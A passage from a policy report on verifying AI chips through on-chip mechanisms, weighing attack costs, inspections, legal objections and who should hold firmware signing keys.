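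Petrie and colleagues accept much of this argument. They say that a device all parties could trust would have to be fully open source, auditable and resistant to tampering by states. No AI accelerator on sale meets those conditions. A verifier may also distrust the company that designed or manufactured the other side's chips, so Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among the obstacles to on-chip verification, especially between the United States and China.

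### An owner with a large budget

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) criticised proposals from RAND and CNAS to enforce export controls with built-in licences. Rohlf, who is sceptical that larger models are more dangerous, compares these licences to the digital locks that media companies use against copying. He notes that CNAS cited the iPhone's security as an encouraging example. But a state that frees thousands of AI chips from export controls gains far more than an attacker who breaks an iPhone's protections, so it would spend much more on the attack. It would also own the chips it was attacking.

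He also argues that the cost of defeating the licences must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. If the attacker spends *F* on finding a method and *c* on applying it to each of *N* chips, the average cost per chip is

*F* ÷ *N* + *c*

Suppose that finding a method costs $50 million. A software flaw common to every chip might then cost $100 per chip to use, while extracting a unique key from each chip might cost $20,000. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a large owner is a special problem:

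| Chips | Cost per chip with a shared flaw | Cost per chip with unique keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,100 | $70,000 |
| 100,000 | $600 | $20,500 |

Neither attack is worthwhile for someone with 1,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each. For someone with 100,000, exploiting the shared flaw would cost $60 million, only 2% of the chips' price. Unique keys would raise that to about $2 billion, which might deter a company but perhaps not a state.

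Rohlf doubts that software alone could provide enough protection. The protected areas where chips run sensitive software often have the same kinds of flaws as ordinary operating systems. These flaws are also difficult to fix, because the adversary has the chip and can decline to install patches. He adds that licences would achieve little unless every sufficiently powerful GPU had them, because the adversary would use the GPUs that didn't.

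His argument is strongest against functions that restrict a chip, because breaking a licence gives the attacker valuable computing power. A location check doesn't stop a smuggled chip from working, so a smuggler who disconnects it loses only the appearance of compliance. A large budget would be more useful to an owner who needed to keep sending false reports, such as a state that had signed a treaty and wanted to cheat secretly.

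### When seals and inspections could be enough

Petrie and Aarne hold that a reporting function doesn't have to be unbreakable if inspectors can find signs of tampering, which is also the usual reply to Rohlf.

Suppose an owner has physically altered 100 of the 10,000 accelerators in a data centre, and an inspector examines 300 at random. If every alteration leaves a visible mark, the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance is still about 91% if a fifth of the alterations leave no mark. Imperfect seals can therefore still deter an owner who fears discovery.

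Physical inspection works much less well against the shared software flaw that worries Rohlf. A software attack might leave the enclosure untouched, so an inspector could examine all 10,000 and find nothing. Inspectors would need independent evidence, such as the data centre's power use.

Inspections also require access. A country that has signed an agreement might admit inspectors, and a cloud company in Malaysia might have to do so under its contract with Nvidia. But inspectors can't check a smuggled chip in an unknown building in China. Seals and inspections may be enough for a treaty or a cooperative customer, but they can't replace the search for missing chips.

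### What expert groups have concluded

In a 2025 paper that drew on an interdisciplinary workshop, O'Gara and colleagues see promise in using chips to verify facts about AI development but treat how to build such systems as an open question. O'Gara's coauthors include Petrie, who helped design FlexHEGs, and Gabriel Kulp, who led RAND's proposal for licensed chips, so the group is well informed but not disinterested. A workshop is also good for finding problems but poor for measuring them, because participants can agree that an attack is plausible without knowing whether it would cost $1 million or $1 billion.

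Baker and colleagues say that on-chip verification offers the clearest view of a chip's code and data, because other methods have to infer the chip's activity from outside. But they also say it faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges", and they expect security to be difficult to improve on any high-performance chip. They therefore treat on-chip verification as one of six layers, so that a verifier could still use the others if one failed.

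Others think politics is the greater obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption, not technical feasibility, is the main limit on hardware governance. It suggests subsidising pilot projects with governed chips in health systems, farm advice and education, where the benefits would be easy to see. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) also calls the main constraint political.

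The disagreement arises partly because people have different functions in mind. Nvidia's GPUs can already respond to a location check, so politics may well be the main obstacle to that function. A meter that must resist a hostile state still has serious technical problems. A pilot in a friendly hospital would do little to solve them, because the hospital would have no reason to attack the meter.

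### Legal objections to compelled reporting

A legal duty to report would raise questions about privacy and trade secrets. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would verify the reports, how they would keep the information secure and whether collecting it would violate companies' rights. They recommend collecting only what is needed to check a developer's account, such as whether a training run has crossed a computing threshold. They also suggest snapshots of the model's weights. A developer may consider the weights its most valuable secret, but a hash of the snapshot would reveal much less than the snapshot itself.

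Mandated monitoring of AI chips has been compared to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple, when the agency wanted help getting into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the case, so the courts never decided whether the government could force Apple to help. A law that expressly required chip makers to provide a reporting function would put the government in a stronger position, but companies could still challenge how much information it demanded.

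The iPhone case also shows why a foreign buyer may not care much that a private company holds the keys. If the maker's government can compel the maker to use them, the buyer has to worry about both.

### Four possible key holders

The most powerful key in a monitoring system is the one that approves firmware, because its holder can change what every monitor reports. Makers hold it today, but a law or treaty could give it to someone else:

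| Holder of the firmware key | Possible abuse | If the key leaks | If the holder refuses to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Approving firmware that hides a good customer's violations or does more than the maker disclosed | The maker can issue repairs, but its whole product line is at risk | Faults go unrepaired |
| One government | Spying on foreign owners or threatening to interfere with their chips | Foreign owners may not learn of the leak | Foreign owners have little recourse |
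| A third party | Misusing its access, or yielding to the country where it is based | Owners depend on its ability to respond | A replacement needs a spare key or the old holder's approval |
| Several states jointly | Enough of them could combine against the rest | One stolen key isn't enough to approve firmware | Enough refusals block every change, including repairs |

A chip's maker knows it best and can respond quickly to a fault, but it also earns money from the customers it would be checking. In December, senators from both parties pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. According to Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, the committee's chairman asked whether such companies could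 be trusted "without perpetual oversight". He was asking about export controls, but the same question would arise if Nvidia alone decided which firmware gave accurate reports.

A government has less reason to protect a customer and more reason to use the key for other purposes. An ally might accept a location check run by the US government but refuse to let it approve firmware for the ally's chips, since it could use the same key to add an off-switch. Giving the key to a third party would help only if that party were independent. CSET prefers that a company certified by BIS run the landmark servers, but a Chinese buyer would probably see even that company as an arm of the US government.

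A leaked signing key would do the most harm if the chips couldn't replace the matching public key, because they would keep accepting firmware signed with the leaked key. A remote verifier might detect an unfamiliar firmware hash in the attestation report, but only if the part of the chip that records hashes had not been compromised.

With joint custody, the states would have to decide how many approvals a change needs. Suppose that each holder has a 2% chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year and a 10% chance of refusing to approve an urgent repair:

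| Arrangement | Chance that thieves can approve firmware | Chance that refusals block the repair |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 10% |
| Two holders, both must approve | 0.04% | 19% |
| Five holders, any three must approve | 0.008% | 0.9% |

Five holders do better on both measures, but only if key thefts and refusals are independent across holders. States form alliances, and the same software flaw could expose several keys at once. If three of the five were American allies, China could be bound by firmware it had voted against. If China insisted on a veto, it could block a repair that the other four considered urgent.

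A refusal would do more harm to chips that need licences than to chips that only report their location. Chips that only report their location keep working while the key holders argue, though their reports may become unreliable.

Joint custody of the keys would probably take longer to negotiate than to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, and that building stronger security into new chips would take two to five. The processor would need far less computing power than the accelerator, so more companies might be able to make one, and inspectors would have a simpler design to check. Bernabei and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency began eleven years after the first American proposals for international control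 of nuclear material in 1946. At that pace, a joint key holder for AI chips proposed now would begin work at the end of 2037.
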